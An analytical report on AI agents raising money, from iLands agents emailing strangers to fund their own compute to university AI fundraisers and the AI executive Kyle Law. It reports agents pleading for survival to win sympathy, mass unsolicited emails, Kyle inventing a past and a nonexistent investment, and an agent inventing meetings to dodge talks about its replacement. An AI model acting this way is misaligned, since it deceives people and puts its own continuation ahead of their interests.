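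Human helpers are hard to separate from the audience because some viewers also helped the agents. In 2025, people in the chat helped when the agents could not use a website, and Binksmith says that models of that generation needed such help to make progress. People in the chat also sent the agents on errands unrelated to charity. In 2026, a supporter called Minuteandone reported broken links and told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it could not do. Minuteandone also objected that the campaign's thank-you letter generator felt like lying, because the letters were not personal and did not come from the agents.

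There is little sign that the agents persuaded people who weren't already interested in them. Their press emails often failed to go out, and their campaign pages depended on people coming across them. A few 2026 gifts, however, seem to have come from contacts the agents had made before asking for money. One came from a person who had helped Gemini verify an account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another came with a message signed by a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and its human principal, who had met the Village's agents during an earlier project and discussed identity with them.

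Most of the money therefore probably came from interest in the experiment, with human help making the 2025 campaign possible and the agents' own persuasion adding a small part. Nobody asked the donors why they gave, so more exact shares would be guesswork.

Sage largely controlled the agents' connection to this audience. It ran the website, newsletter and chat through which people followed the agents, and it could close the chat whatever the agents or their viewers wanted. Kokotajlo, who had proposed the project, announced in *My pitch for the AI Village* that he would donate $100,000 so that the agents could run for longer. This was about 50 times what the agents had raised for the two charities.

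## Agents that email strangers to pay for their own running costs

The AI Village's agents raised money for charities while Sage and its donors covered the cost of running them. In the summer and autumn of 2026, other AI agents began asking strangers for money to keep themselves running. Most of the known cases come from iLands, a platform where anyone can create an agent with a name, a picture and a lasting memory. In their emails, the agents typically offered a small service for about $20 and often explained that their budgets were running out.

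### The iLands budget

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, described the agents' budget in a post reproduced by Smith (2026), a freelance writer who had received several of the emails. An agent spends an internal currency, called tokens, whenever it thinks, replies or makes something, and 1,000 tokens stand for about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. The average agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents, so the starting balance lasts roughly two to six weeks. An agent that reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. In September, Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, 173 of them in Deep Rest, and said that iLands was paying much of the computing cost itself.

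If the operator's own figures are right, a $20 payment spent entirely on tokens would run an average agent for 87 days.

*Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, sketches how such a system probably works. A controlling program runs the agent in a loop much like the AI Village's, keeps its budget and sets how long the agent runs. The agent can try to earn tokens, but the operator decides what the tokens buy.

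### What the agents offered

Smith received more than a dozen emails in three days, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). One came from an agent called Leo Ashford, which told him his website repeated a myth about the origin of the 404 error and offered to do his research. The usual fee was around $25. Smith, who makes his living from this kind of research, took the offers as an insult.

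*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists other offers, including a $20 fact-check, descriptions of surveillance footage, and a report on small errors in out-of-print maps. An agent called Manuel offered "walks", in which it looked at a place on Street View and described what it saw. In its email to the newsletter *Things That Caught My Attention*, Manuel said it was 18 days old and had made no sales, and it got the newsletter's name wrong.

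Some agents cited their own need for money when asking for work. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent called Yun, which had received no orders in 26 days and wrote that its shrinking budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Yun's profile picture looked like a child not yet in their teens, and its profile included the line "once i decide you're mine, i stay". Tangermann suspected that the agents' human names were meant to win sympathy, though the platform's users may simply have liked them. The emails he received did identify their senders as AI agents in the subject line.

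Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work. Given his field, Sebo may be more likely than most people to care whether an agent keeps running. Tang apologised to him, saying a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, and iLands added an unsubscribe link.

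### Two agents with other budgets

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* in September 2026. The first was from Tenner, which described itself as an autonomous copy of Claude with its own server, a crypto wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. Its operator had forbidden it to borrow the operator's identity, to forge documents or defeat identity checks, or to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

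Tenner wrote that in 20 hours it had never reached an identity check. Captchas kept it off several sites, and others rejected its server's address. One forum deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. Payment services and freelance marketplaces take about two days to pay out, too long for an agent with one day. A marketplace for AI agents let it in, but the only task that paid quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50.

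Tenner offered Schneier these findings without asking for money, and complained that websites treat bots that admit to being bots no better than those that hide it. When a reader asked whether a person might have written the emails, Schneier answered "Possibly", though he thought both read like AI. Tenner's own account is therefore the only evidence for its budget and obstacles.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* is the diary of samiopenlife, an agent that tried to support itself on a budget of $30 a day. It earned the $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client. DEV, a site for programmers, banned it without explanation after about 30 days of regular posts, and a Japanese platform also suspended it. One marketplace rejected all its bids, and it never got any work through another. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it appears to be the daily budget multiplied by the number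 of days, not a total of actual bills.

The diary ends with an appeal to buy a $5 collection of essays. Whether the agent continued was mostly up to the person who had paid for most of its running time, though readers might conclude from the appeal that it would stop without their purchases. At $30 a day, $50 covers only 40 hours, and this person had paid for the other 77 days or so. Replacing that funding would take six buyers a day.

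### Reported earnings

| Agent | What it sold | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | Work on a business's local visibility | $105 | iLands, the operator |
| Miya | Rights to two songs | $100 | iLands, the operator |
| Arden | A history of a railway tunnel | $25 | iLands, the operator |
| Colin Grigson | A bassline | $25 | iLands, the operator |
| Aria Darklight | A Dungeons & Dragons adventure | $20 | iLands, the operator |
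| Pip | An essay about its "life" | $8 | Bronsdon, the buyer |
| samiopenlife | A bot | $50 | samiopenlife, the agent |

The first five amounts, which total $275, come from the platform's home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, where iLands had an incentive to show its best cases. The page listed 77,508 active agents on 23 October. If these still used 23 cents a day on average, $275 would have kept them all running for about 22 minutes. The page features only 20 agents, so total earnings were presumably higher, but they would have to be vastly higher to cover the agents' costs.

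Pip's sale is the only one in the table with a figure from the buyer. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, posted about an email from Pip, and the post drew 1.19 million views. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes seeing the post and contacting Pip out of curiosity. iLands reports a similar start for another agent, Zack Addy, whose letter was shared by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Both agents reached an audience through a person with an established reputation. As with the AI Village, people probably paid partly for the novelty of dealing with an AI agent.

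### The operator's incentive and the model's goals

Suppose an agent spends one cent on computing for each email it sends asking for $20. It breaks even if one recipient in 2,000 pays. If each recipient spends 30 seconds on the email, those 2,000 people lose almost 17 hours in total, which the agent's budget doesn't count. If adding a line about running out of tokens persuades one person in 1,000 to pay, the agent's income doubles although its product is no better. An agent on such a budget can therefore earn more by cultivating sympathy, whatever goals its training gave it.

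This incentive comes from the operator. Oberman's adviser builds reliance because its reward depends on approval, and an iLands agent has a similar reason to make people care about it. If the model itself had this goal, the goal would show up in other settings too. iLands could test for this by giving some agents a balance that never falls and comparing their emails with the rest. If those agents stopped pleading, the budget would be the more likely explanation.

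Even an email that sounds frightened is poor evidence that an agent wishes to survive. Tang calls tokens "metabolism" and writes that agents earn their own living. A model that has read such a description and is playing a character will readily write about survival. An operator that collects farewells from its agents will also get moving ones. Another platform, described on build or die's *The Graveyard*, displays the last words of 66 agents whose deposits ran out or whose users ended them. One wrote with regret that it had been going to do much more with its email list.

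The emails also varied a good deal. JayJay, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, reproduces a pitch from an iLands agent called Razzlo, which offered a $20 research brief on a software product's competitors and did not mention its own needs. Yun avoided a publication that refused AI writing. Valdris, an agent trying to sell a Dungeons & Dragons adventure for 2,500 tokens (about $2.50), did the same. Codega (2026), in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, followed its public log, which shows that it read one site's rules against AI work and did not write to that site. An agent determined to get money by any means might have hidden that it was an AI. However, this is only weak evidence of restraint, because pitches to those publications would probably have failed anyway.

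Tang may be right that nobody directed the emails, but the company would still be responsible for the incentive. Users' instructions also matter. Codega thinks the person who created Valdris probably told it to make something and market it.

A survival budget can also favour appealing agents even if none of them wants to survive. Agents whose emails bring in money run longer and send more emails, while the others stop, and users may copy the characters that did well. In September this process had barely begun at iLands, where only 0.6% of agents were in Deep Rest and the company was subsidising the others. It would become much stronger if the subsidy ended.

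### Why so few people paid

Captchas, rejection of its server's address and slow payouts explain much of what happened to Tenner. Samiopenlife's trouble was account bans, which also destroyed its reputation before it could be of use. When it lost its DEV account, a month of posts there became useless. But the iLands agents had working email addresses and reached plenty of inboxes, and they still sold very little, so their main problem must have come after delivery.

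Some recipients were suspicious of AI. Valdris asked Rascal, the games publication where Codega works, to announce its adventure, and Rascal declined under a policy against AI work. Other recipients were more open. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a seller called Elif that admitted to being an AI agent with no customers. Danjou kept talking to it and found the conversation more useful than most cold emails from humans. JayJay also credited Razzlo with being open about what it was and could not fault its choice of recipient. But JayJay objected that an agent can write a well-researched email to everyone who posts on a forum, so the research no longer shows that anyone cares about the recipient.

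The weakness of the offers probably mattered more. Valdris's adventure for beginners included three dragons but none of the statistics needed to run a fight. Tangermann pointed out that a publication willing to print AI writing could get it from ChatGPT for free. Even if the writing were good, a buyer with access to a similar model would have little reason to pay a stranger's agent. The seller needs to offer something the buyer can't generate, such as a record of reliable work.

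The agents had no track record, and iLands made it hard for them to build one because recipients saw them all as a single sender. Someone who has already had 12 emails from iLands is unlikely to read the 13th with an open mind, even if the agent that sent it has never written to anyone before. The unsubscribe link lets a recipient block every iLands agent at once. Each agent can gain from sending one more email, but all of them share the damage to the platform's reputation, so one agent holding back achieves little.

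An unknown freelancer who emailed strangers about Street View would probably sell very little too, so there is no good human comparison. In *The $200/Month CEO*, Grove, an AI agent that did outreach for a startup, reports sending more than 5,000 emails in 90 days and getting about 10 real replies (0.2%). Its email provider then restricted the account. By that count, which is also self-reported, most of the failure happens before anyone considers the price.

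### Whether more capable agents would earn more

These results may not hold for better agents. An agent that spends 23 cents a day can't do much thinking, and many of the products had flaws that a stronger model would fix. But Samiopenlife had about 130 times the average iLands agent's daily budget and found only one client, though a single agent is weak evidence either way.

A more capable agent would gain most by choosing recipients and persuading them more effectively, or by getting past the barriers that stopped Tenner. It would still have to wait for its accounts to age and its payments to clear, and buyers could also use better models to do more of the work themselves. The rules on honesty would matter more for such an agent, because hiding that it was an AI would become easier and more profitable.

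Low earnings are therefore little reassurance about the design. At 23 cents a day, an agent costs $84 a year to run, slightly more than four payments of $20. It could raise that much without a business, from a few people who would be sorry to see it stop. One such person is the journalist Neylon (2026), who complains in *Laoise*, a column for the Dublin InQuirer, about iLands agents that tried to assign stories and lectured on ethics, but still hopes they survive.

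## AI fundraisers and sales agents working in an organisation's name

An AI agent that writes for a university starts with the university's name, a list of past donors and decades of goodwill, whereas the iLands agents had to win strangers' trust from nothing. The best-documented agents of this kind, and the nearest real equivalent of Ada, are the *virtual engagement officers* (VEOs) that the Boston company Givzey sells to universities, hospitals and charities under the name Version2.ai.

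### How a virtual engagement officer works

Emily Groccia, a vice president at Givzey, says about 3% of donors ever hear from a human fundraiser personally. Fundraisers at Bay Path University in Massachusetts, which acquired Cambridge College in 2024, looked after about 1,000 of the two institutions' 90,000 graduates and other contacts. In Wilmington Trust's November 2025 webinar *Raising Money with Autonomous AI Fundraising*, Groccia and two Bay Path fundraisers explained how VEOs reach some of the rest.

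The client first chooses about 1,000 people for the VEO's portfolio. Bay Path picked people who had recently donated, volunteered or attended an event, and prioritised graduates with a major anniversary. For Cambridge College, whose records it trusted less, it also checked that each person had opened a recent email. The university then writes to tell everyone on the list that an AI will contact them, and the VEO also says it is an AI when it introduces itself. In its videos, Bay Path's VEO, Ava Walker, looks like a friendly woman and describes itself as "powered entirely by artificial intelligence".

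Ava then contacts each person about once a month, mostly by text and email. Occasionally it sends a video or a note written by a robot with a real pen. One part of the system decides whether the next message should be a request for money, a thank-you or something to keep the person interested, such as an invitation. It then writes the message using the university's newsletters, event notices and past appeals.

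People can reply to Ava, which is the main difference from a newsletter. If Ava can't answer a question, it asks a member of staff. It also hands the conversation to a human when someone wants to discuss a bequest or pay for a scholarship. Some Bay Path graduates have used their exchanges with Ava to offer internships or volunteer for student panels.

A VEO's memory depends partly on the client's records. NonProfit PRO's *Givzey Autonomous Frontline Fundraiser Gains Memory with Blackbaud Integration* describes how the College of Charleston's VEO got direct access to the donor database so it could answer questions about past gifts. Bay Path receives a weekly file of Ava's activity and copies what it needs into its own database.

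AI fundraisers can work under light supervision. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) describes Scarlet, the Illinois Institute of Technology's VEO. Susan Lewers, who oversees Scarlet, doesn't approve its messages in advance, just as she doesn't check her colleagues' emails. But she added her own phone number to its portfolio, and she briefly panicked when a year-end video arrived that she had never seen. The video contained only approved material. Scarlet reports to her every week and asks whether she wants anything changed.

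### The money raised

All the totals below come from Givzey. They appear in the webinar, the Chronicle's article, a press release by Givzey (2026) and Pulse 2.0's *Givzey*, a news item based on a later announcement.

| Date | Total raised | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $100 | First gift, to the College of Charleston |
| May 2025 | $1 million | 35,000 donors in portfolios |
| July 2025 | $2 million | 50 institutions |
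| November 2025 | $4 million | More than 100 institutions |
| March 2026 | $10 million | Largest gift so far, $100,000 to La Salle University |
| About August 2026 | $20 million | 200 institutions |

Most of the gifts were small. The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions*, which reads like the company's own copy, reports more than 25,000 gifts when the total was $4 million, an average of about $160.

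The La Salle gift equalled about 625 of these. Givzey announced that its VEO, John, had closed the gift on its own. Graham Smialowski, who works in La Salle's fundraising office, made the slightly weaker claim that the gift came "from John's portfolio", which shows that the donor was on John's list. The announcement leaves out what John wrote, whether the donor had given before and whether they had ever met anyone from La Salle. Smialowski also said that the university had not expected the gift, which is some evidence that its staff had not arranged it, though universities sometimes receive large gifts that nobody asked for.

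### What donors would have given anyway

The totals count gifts from people the VEOs were contacting, some of whom would have given anyway. Givzey has not published a comparison with similar donors who had no VEO.

Bucknell University's VEO had raised more than $250,000 by August 2025, while Givzey had hoped for $60,000 at most. According to Groccia, the donors in its portfolio had a history of giving $5,000 or $10,000 over the previous three to five years. Even on the lowest reading, $5,000 over five years, 1,000 such donors would normally give $1 million a year in total. The amount credited to the VEO is about a quarter of that, and an ordinary good or bad year could change the portfolio's giving by as much.

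William & Mary, a university in Virginia, was more cautious and assigned its VEO, Wren, people who had never donated or seemed unlikely to give much. Its senior fundraiser, Matthew Lambert, told the Chronicle that the results would have been better with stronger prospects. He is surely right, but this also means that a VEO's total reflects the donors on its list as much as its skill.

Givzey's strongest figure is that 43% of the donors its VEOs engaged gave more than they had the year before, but again there is no comparison group. Some donors raise their gifts every year, and if "engaged" means answering the VEO, those donors were probably the keenest to begin with. Adam Martel, Givzey's founder, also told the Chronicle that VEOs are replacing a lot of direct mail. A donor who used to answer a letter in November and now answers a text would count towards the VEO's total without giving any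 more than before.

Givzey reports that the average client gets back about four times what it spends in a year. If that means four dollars in gifts for each dollar of cost, the VEO pays for itself only if at least a quarter of the gifts would not have come otherwise. That seems achievable for people who had heard nothing personal from their university in 20 years, but less certain for Bucknell's regular donors. The totals could also miss some of a VEO's effect, for example if its contact with a donor led to a large gift later made through a human colleague.

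A client could cheaply test whether being in a fundraiser's portfolio changes how much donors give. Most clients have far more suitable donors than portfolio places, so they could fill the places by lottery and compare gifts from the donors who were selected with gifts from those who weren't.

The most relevant experiment gives little reason for optimism about AI fundraisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of a win they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they chose to donate. But the advisers were there to give advice rather than raise money, and one chat with a stranger is a poor model of a year of messages from one's old university.

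### Customers who know the seller is an AI

The evidence on sales is better, because sellers can easily assign customers at random. In a classic experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), chatbots or human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as a proficient worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. When customers were told about the chatbot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same chatbot. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, which few people had at the time.

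Later studies seem to find a smaller penalty for disclosing that a caller is an AI. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 lorry drivers on a Chinese freight platform that used a voice chatbot to offer them loads. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut drivers' response rate by about 11%, but adding filler words and interjections to its speech recovered some of the lost responses. Disclosure alone may therefore not settle the matter, since a company can tell customers they are talking to a machine and still make it sound as human as possible.

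*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, run on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent he tested, Javo, which greets visitors as an "AI shopping assistant". Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent. On 20 sites that already had human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who wrote to Javo went on to buy, book or become a promising lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to a person. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a human. Customers rated the two almost identically.

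This trial did not vary disclosure, so it cannot show how much Javo lost by saying it was an AI. It suggests that a seller that says it is an AI can match ordinary chat staff despite any loss. But the comparison covers only visitors who started a chat, and people who dislike bots may not have started one. Tannenbaum planned to check this by comparing everyone assigned to each option, but the paper reports no result.

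Among visitors who used the chat, Javo also had a 21.6% higher conversion rate than an agent that ran on GPT-5.2, a general model from OpenAI, with the same greeting and chat window. This comparison is close to changing Ada's model while keeping her name. A shop that switched from Javo to GPT-5.2 would lose about 18% of those conversions. The loss would come from a difference in skill, since neither agent had any history with the visitors.

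Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. These figures are harder to believe because they imply that adding the GPT-5.2 agent lowered a site's revenue by about 6%. Tannenbaum does not discuss this drop, which conflicts with an earlier experiment he cites. In that experiment, reported in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. An outside team should repeat the Javo trial before anyone relies on its exact numbers.

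By 2026, people often knew that a seller was an AI even without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot, and 98% of those who saw no label still knew that they had been talking to one. But telling people that the chatbot's purpose was to persuade them made it less persuasive.

Shoppers may be harder to protect in this way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product when an AI had instructions to promote one, compared with 22.4% when they used ordinary search results. Labels disclosing the promotion did little to help. Participants who dealt with the promoting AI were no more likely than others to swap the product for a dollar, so they did not obviously regret their choice. A donor would be in a similar position if they knew that Ava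 was an AI but not that it had a target for raising their gifts.

### Donors who know the fundraiser is an AI

Disclosing the use of AI may harm charities more than shops. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that AI-written and human-written fundraising letters raised donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared once readers learned that an AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a human's letter. In *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), disclosure made people suspect manipulation, and they became less willing to donate. Explaining that AI saved on overheads weakened this reaction.

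*Revealing AI use can hurt nonprofit results and relationships*, a summary by the fundraising company MarketSmart, describes an experiment in which people could pay whatever they liked for a canvas bag, with the money going to a children's charity. Disclosing the use of AI reduced payments when the charity ran the campaign, but not when a company did. If this holds up, we can infer little about Ava's prospects from Javo's success.

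These experiments mostly tested single appeals, whereas a VEO writes for months to people who already know the university, and the university can introduce it in advance. William & Mary initially went further, promising in *W&M Launches Groundbreaking Pilot Program in Autonomous Fundraising* that only people who opted in would hear from the AI. Bay Path instead assigned people to Ava and let them opt out.

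Very few people opt out of messages from an AI fundraiser. Givzey puts the rate at 0.1%, and Bay Path had two opt-outs among 2,000 people, one of them a member of its own faculty who was too busy. Hardly anyone objects strongly enough to opt out, but some of the rest may be displeased and just ignore the texts, which takes less effort.

In *Counterfeit Generosity*, Chappell argues that disclosure at the start is not enough, because a donor may know that the fundraiser is an AI and still, after months of warm messages, respond as if it were a person who cared. He expects such donors to feel cheated eventually. He predicts that bequests will fall first, since he thinks nobody leaves money to an institution where they have never met anyone. Chappell has a commercial reason to object, as he works for Virtuous, whose rival product sends every draft to a human fundraiser for approval. He also admits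 that there are no data yet on how donors feel afterwards. His worry about bequests applies less to VEOs that, like Ava, pass donors considering a bequest to a human.

Some donors treat a VEO as a person. When Wren sends holiday greetings, many recipients wish Wren happy holidays in return, which could be attachment or just good manners.

### Lyzr's funding round

Donors are often loyal to their university before an AI writes to them, but investors are less swayed by sentiment. Lyzr, a New York startup that builds AI agents for businesses, used its own agent, SivaClaw, to deal with investors and help it raise $100 million in July 2026. The agent is named after Lyzr's co-founder Siva Surendira.

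*AI Is No Longer Just Building Companies* (Fry, 2026) reports that SivaClaw drafted investment memos, communicated with more than 130 investors and answered many of their first questions. SivaClaw also tracked which slides of Lyzr's presentation investors spent longest on, so that the founders could see what interested or confused them. Investors offered about $400 million, four times what Lyzr wanted, and SivaClaw helped to work out which of them would suit the company best. The founders told the company's story and negotiated the terms. Humans closed the deals, as *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B* (Chowdhry, 2026) confirms.

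Lyzr already had a good reputation by then. In March, the consulting firm Accenture had led a smaller investment in the company. It valued Lyzr at $250 million, five times its value the previous October, according to Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). Accenture was also a customer, and Entrepreneur India lists it among the investors in an earlier $8 million round. An investor who heard from SivaClaw in the summer could see that a large company had bought the product and then invested in its maker more than once. Investors were also eager to fund almost any kind of AI company.

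For the $8 million round, Lyzr had used a different agent, Agent Sam. Co-founder Anirudh Narayan told IndianStartupNews that Agent Sam had cut fundraising from the usual month to two weeks by answering repetitive questions. He added that the agent "helped start conversations, it didn't close them", and that no campaign would succeed without a solid business behind it.

SivaClaw probably did much the same on a larger scale, saving the founders weeks of work while adding little to investors' willingness to invest. An agent can struggle to get replies when its employer is unknown. Almost all the emails from Grove, the startup outreach agent, went unanswered, although it was writing to different people. Because Lyzr sells AI agents, every competent answer from SivaClaw also demonstrated its product, an advantage most companies would lack. Selling agents also gives Lyzr a reason to exaggerate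 the agent's role, and Narayan called Agent Sam "a great marketing channel".

Lyzr replaced Agent Sam with another agent between the two rounds, and the second round raised more than 12 times as much as the first. Nothing suggests that any investor minded the change. They had bought shares in Lyzr, so they needed to trust the company and its founders rather than the agent.

### What a client loses by changing vendor

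A university that leaves Givzey is in a weaker position than Lyzr, which owned its agent. The university can keep different things in each of the four layers.

The university keeps most of the contact record, because it supplied the donor list and gifts go into its own database. It may not have the full conversations. A weekly file might contain every message or only a line such as "interested in biology", and a new agent could do much more with the full text. Blackbaud's *Agents for Good* advertises a rival VEO that works inside the client's donor database and logs every interaction there. Blackbaud also claims that Givzey's product has no such integration, but the College of Charleston's VEO had direct access to Blackbaud's own database, Raiser's Edge NXT.

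Ava's accounts include an email address and a phone number. An address at the university's domain stays with the university. The number may matter more, since Groccia reports that donors answer texts far more readily than emails. If the vendor registered the number and keeps it, Ava's successor would text donors from a number they don't recognise, and many would take the texts for a scam.

The organisation and the vendor may each own part of the persona. Russell Sage College named its VEO Olivia after its founder, Margaret Olivia Slocum Sage, and no vendor could sensibly claim that association. The faces and voices look more like the vendor's work. The University of Toledo's *UToledo Foundation Embraces Innovation with AI Engagement Officer* describes its VEO, Doug Reynolds, as designed by Givzey. Cleveland State University also has an Ava, and its *CSU Welcomes Second Fully Autonomous AI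 Advancement Team Member* introduces a colleague named Adam. Ownership would depend on each contract. Blackbaud lets clients choose their agent's name and personality, so a university might keep the name but have to replace the face.

The vendor keeps the model and the system around it, including whatever Givzey has learned from more than 250 deployments about when to ask for a gift and how much to ask for. A client that leaves would lose the benefit of that learning, but little of the time it had spent on setup. Bay Path set up its VEOs in about six weeks, with a few staff working on them part-time.

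No university has published what happened to donations after it changed vendors, so the effect of replacing a VEO is unknown, but any loss is probably modest. Givzey's most responsive donors are between 50 and 72, and many have supported the same institution for decades, long before it had a VEO. Martel says they often complain of having heard nothing for 15 or 20 years. They seem to want attention from their university, which a competent replacement could also provide. They would probably notice if the messages stopped altogether, so removing a VEO could reduce donations much more than replacing it.

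Handing donors over from Ava to human fundraisers protects the university from losing them along with the vendor. But it brings back the older risk of losing donors when a fundraiser takes a job at another university, because donors may become loyal to that person, as buyers do to salespeople.

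## Kyle Law on LinkedIn and platform rules for AI accounts

A university and its vendor can agree in a contract who keeps an AI fundraiser's phone number, but they cannot guarantee that a social media platform will let the agent keep an account. In March 2026, LinkedIn had an AI agent called Kyle Law speak to its staff and removed the agent's profile the next day.

Kyle's principal is Evan Ratliff, a journalist whose podcast, *Shell Game*, follows his experiments with AI. In June 2025, Ratliff began building HurumoAI, a startup where he is the only human founder and AI agents run daily operations. Kyle is his cofounder and chief executive. Their product, Sloth Surf, is an app for people who are tempted to procrastinate. It browses the web in their place and emails them a summary.

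### How Kyle remembers people

In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff says he built the agents with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who does AI research. Each agent can write emails, make phone calls and chat with its colleagues, and has its own memory. Kyle's memory is a Google document of about 300 pages that records everything that has happened to Kyle. At first Ratliff told Kyle only that it was thinking of founding a startup. When he asked about its past, Kyle made up an education at Stanford and jobs at two earlier startups. The answers went into the document, and Kyle kept repeating them.

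Strangers can also get false entries into the document. If someone writes to Kyle about a trip they supposedly took together, it plays along, claims to remember where they ate, and records the friendship. In the AI Village, o1 invented its four philanthropists without any prompting. Someone could also fill Kyle's contact record with false friends to get information out of Kyle.

Ratliff often changes the models behind his agents. By February 2026 he mostly used the latest version of Claude, but he used an older Gemini model for simple jobs such as sorting email. Kyle kept its name and its notes through these changes, as Ada would if the charity replaced only the model.

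### The LinkedIn profile

Ratliff told each of his agents to create a LinkedIn profile, and they filled in the details themselves. Because its terms do not allow bots, LinkedIn soon banned all of them except Kyle. Kyle had opened its profile in August 2025 and posted every two days. According to Ratliff's account in WIRED, Kyle's posts got more impressions than his own.

In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff calls Kyle an exceptional LinkedIn poster. It had mastered posts with a short, confident opening, two paragraphs of advice and a question for readers. Kyle sometimes contradicted itself, writing in one post that hiring was easy and keeping people was hard, and in another that hiring was hard. It gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew it was an AI.

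LinkedIn's marketing department had heard *Shell Game* and asked Ratliff to talk about AI agents. The staff were fans of Kyle and wanted it to speak too. Ratliff thinks more than 500 employees attended the video talk. The timing of the ban suggests that the talk drew attention to a profile the company had overlooked for months.

According to Ratliff, LinkedIn argued that Kyle's activity was "inauthentic engagement". He replied that people on LinkedIn aren't authentic either, and that half of them already use AI to write their posts. But someone who posts chatbot text under their own name still has a reputation to lose if the advice is bad. Nobody's reputation depended on Kyle's profile in the same way, although Ratliff's connection with it was public.

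### What Ratliff lost and kept

The 300 connections disappeared with the profile. Ratliff mentions no transfer of them to his own account, and LinkedIn has no obvious reason to arrange one for a profile it considers illegitimate. He could have saved the names beforehand, but he would still have had to invite each person again. PhoneDog once claimed in court that each follower was worth $2.50 a month, a figure it had good reason to set high. At that rate, 300 connections would be worth $750 a month.

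The formula for replacement loss does not fit this case because Ratliff replaced nothing. Kyle kept its email address, memory and manner, and went on pitching to investors. Ratliff could change the model behind Kyle without losing any connections, but once LinkedIn had removed the account, no change of model could restore them. PhoneDog and JLM Couture fought former workers over who owned an account, whereas Kyle and Ratliff were on the same side and both lost access.

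Ratliff may have lost less than one would guess from the number. LinkedIn's staff knew Kyle from Ratliff's podcast, and many of the connections who knew Kyle was an AI had probably heard of it there too. If so, they were already part of Ratliff's audience, and he can still reach them through the show. Kyle's posts got more impressions than Ratliff's own, but this is weak evidence that Kyle had a separate audience, since Ratliff admits that he doesn't care about posting on LinkedIn. The ban also gave Ratliff a good story, and he was the guest on a TechStuff episode about it, *LinkedIn Loved This AI Agent. And Then They Banned It*.

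Kyle's following did not bring in any investment either. Ratliff can ask it to find hundreds of investors interested in AI and send each a tailored email, which takes about 15 minutes. Some reply only to ask where it got their address. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Kyle had raised nothing by May 2026, though it had once claimed a seven-figure investment that did not exist.

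There is no sign that Kyle sought its following for its own purposes. Ratliff's agents do nothing until something triggers them, such as an email or a calendar alert, and he had told Kyle to make the profile. When Ratliff considered replacing Kyle as chief executive with Megan Flores, the agent in charge of sales and marketing, Megan objected that it did not want to go behind Kyle's back. Megan also tended to cut calls on the subject short by inventing another meeting. Ratliff suspects that the agents were imitating how people in their training data escape awkward conversations, which seems more likely than loyalty to Kyle.

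### Rules on LinkedIn, X and Meta's platforms

LinkedIn already required every profile to represent a real person in 2022, before AI agents could do office work. Michigan Public's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022) describes a sales message that Renée DiResta received from a "Keenan Ramsey", whose profile picture showed only one earring and bits of hair that vanished and reappeared. LinkedIn has since removed at least two profiles for AI "co-workers", according to 404 Media. One of them, for Ella, had a badge meant for job seekers and a claim that the AI would outperform any human social media team.

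Platforms have good reasons to be strict about AI accounts. When the link-sharing site Digg relaunched, spammers noticed that Google still treated links from it as a sign of quality. In a blog post quoted by Rogelberg (2026), Digg wrote that AI agents and automated accounts had found the site within hours, and that they were more numerous and sophisticated than it had expected. The spammers wanted to use the reputation Digg had built over years, and flooding the site could have destroyed that reputation.

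The platforms differ in how much room they leave for AI accounts.

| Platform | Position on AI accounts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | A profile must represent a real person | Removed Kyle, its AI colleagues and at least two AI "co-workers" |
| X | Allows automated accounts, and introduced a label for them in 2022 | Luna, an AI singer, can post without a human |
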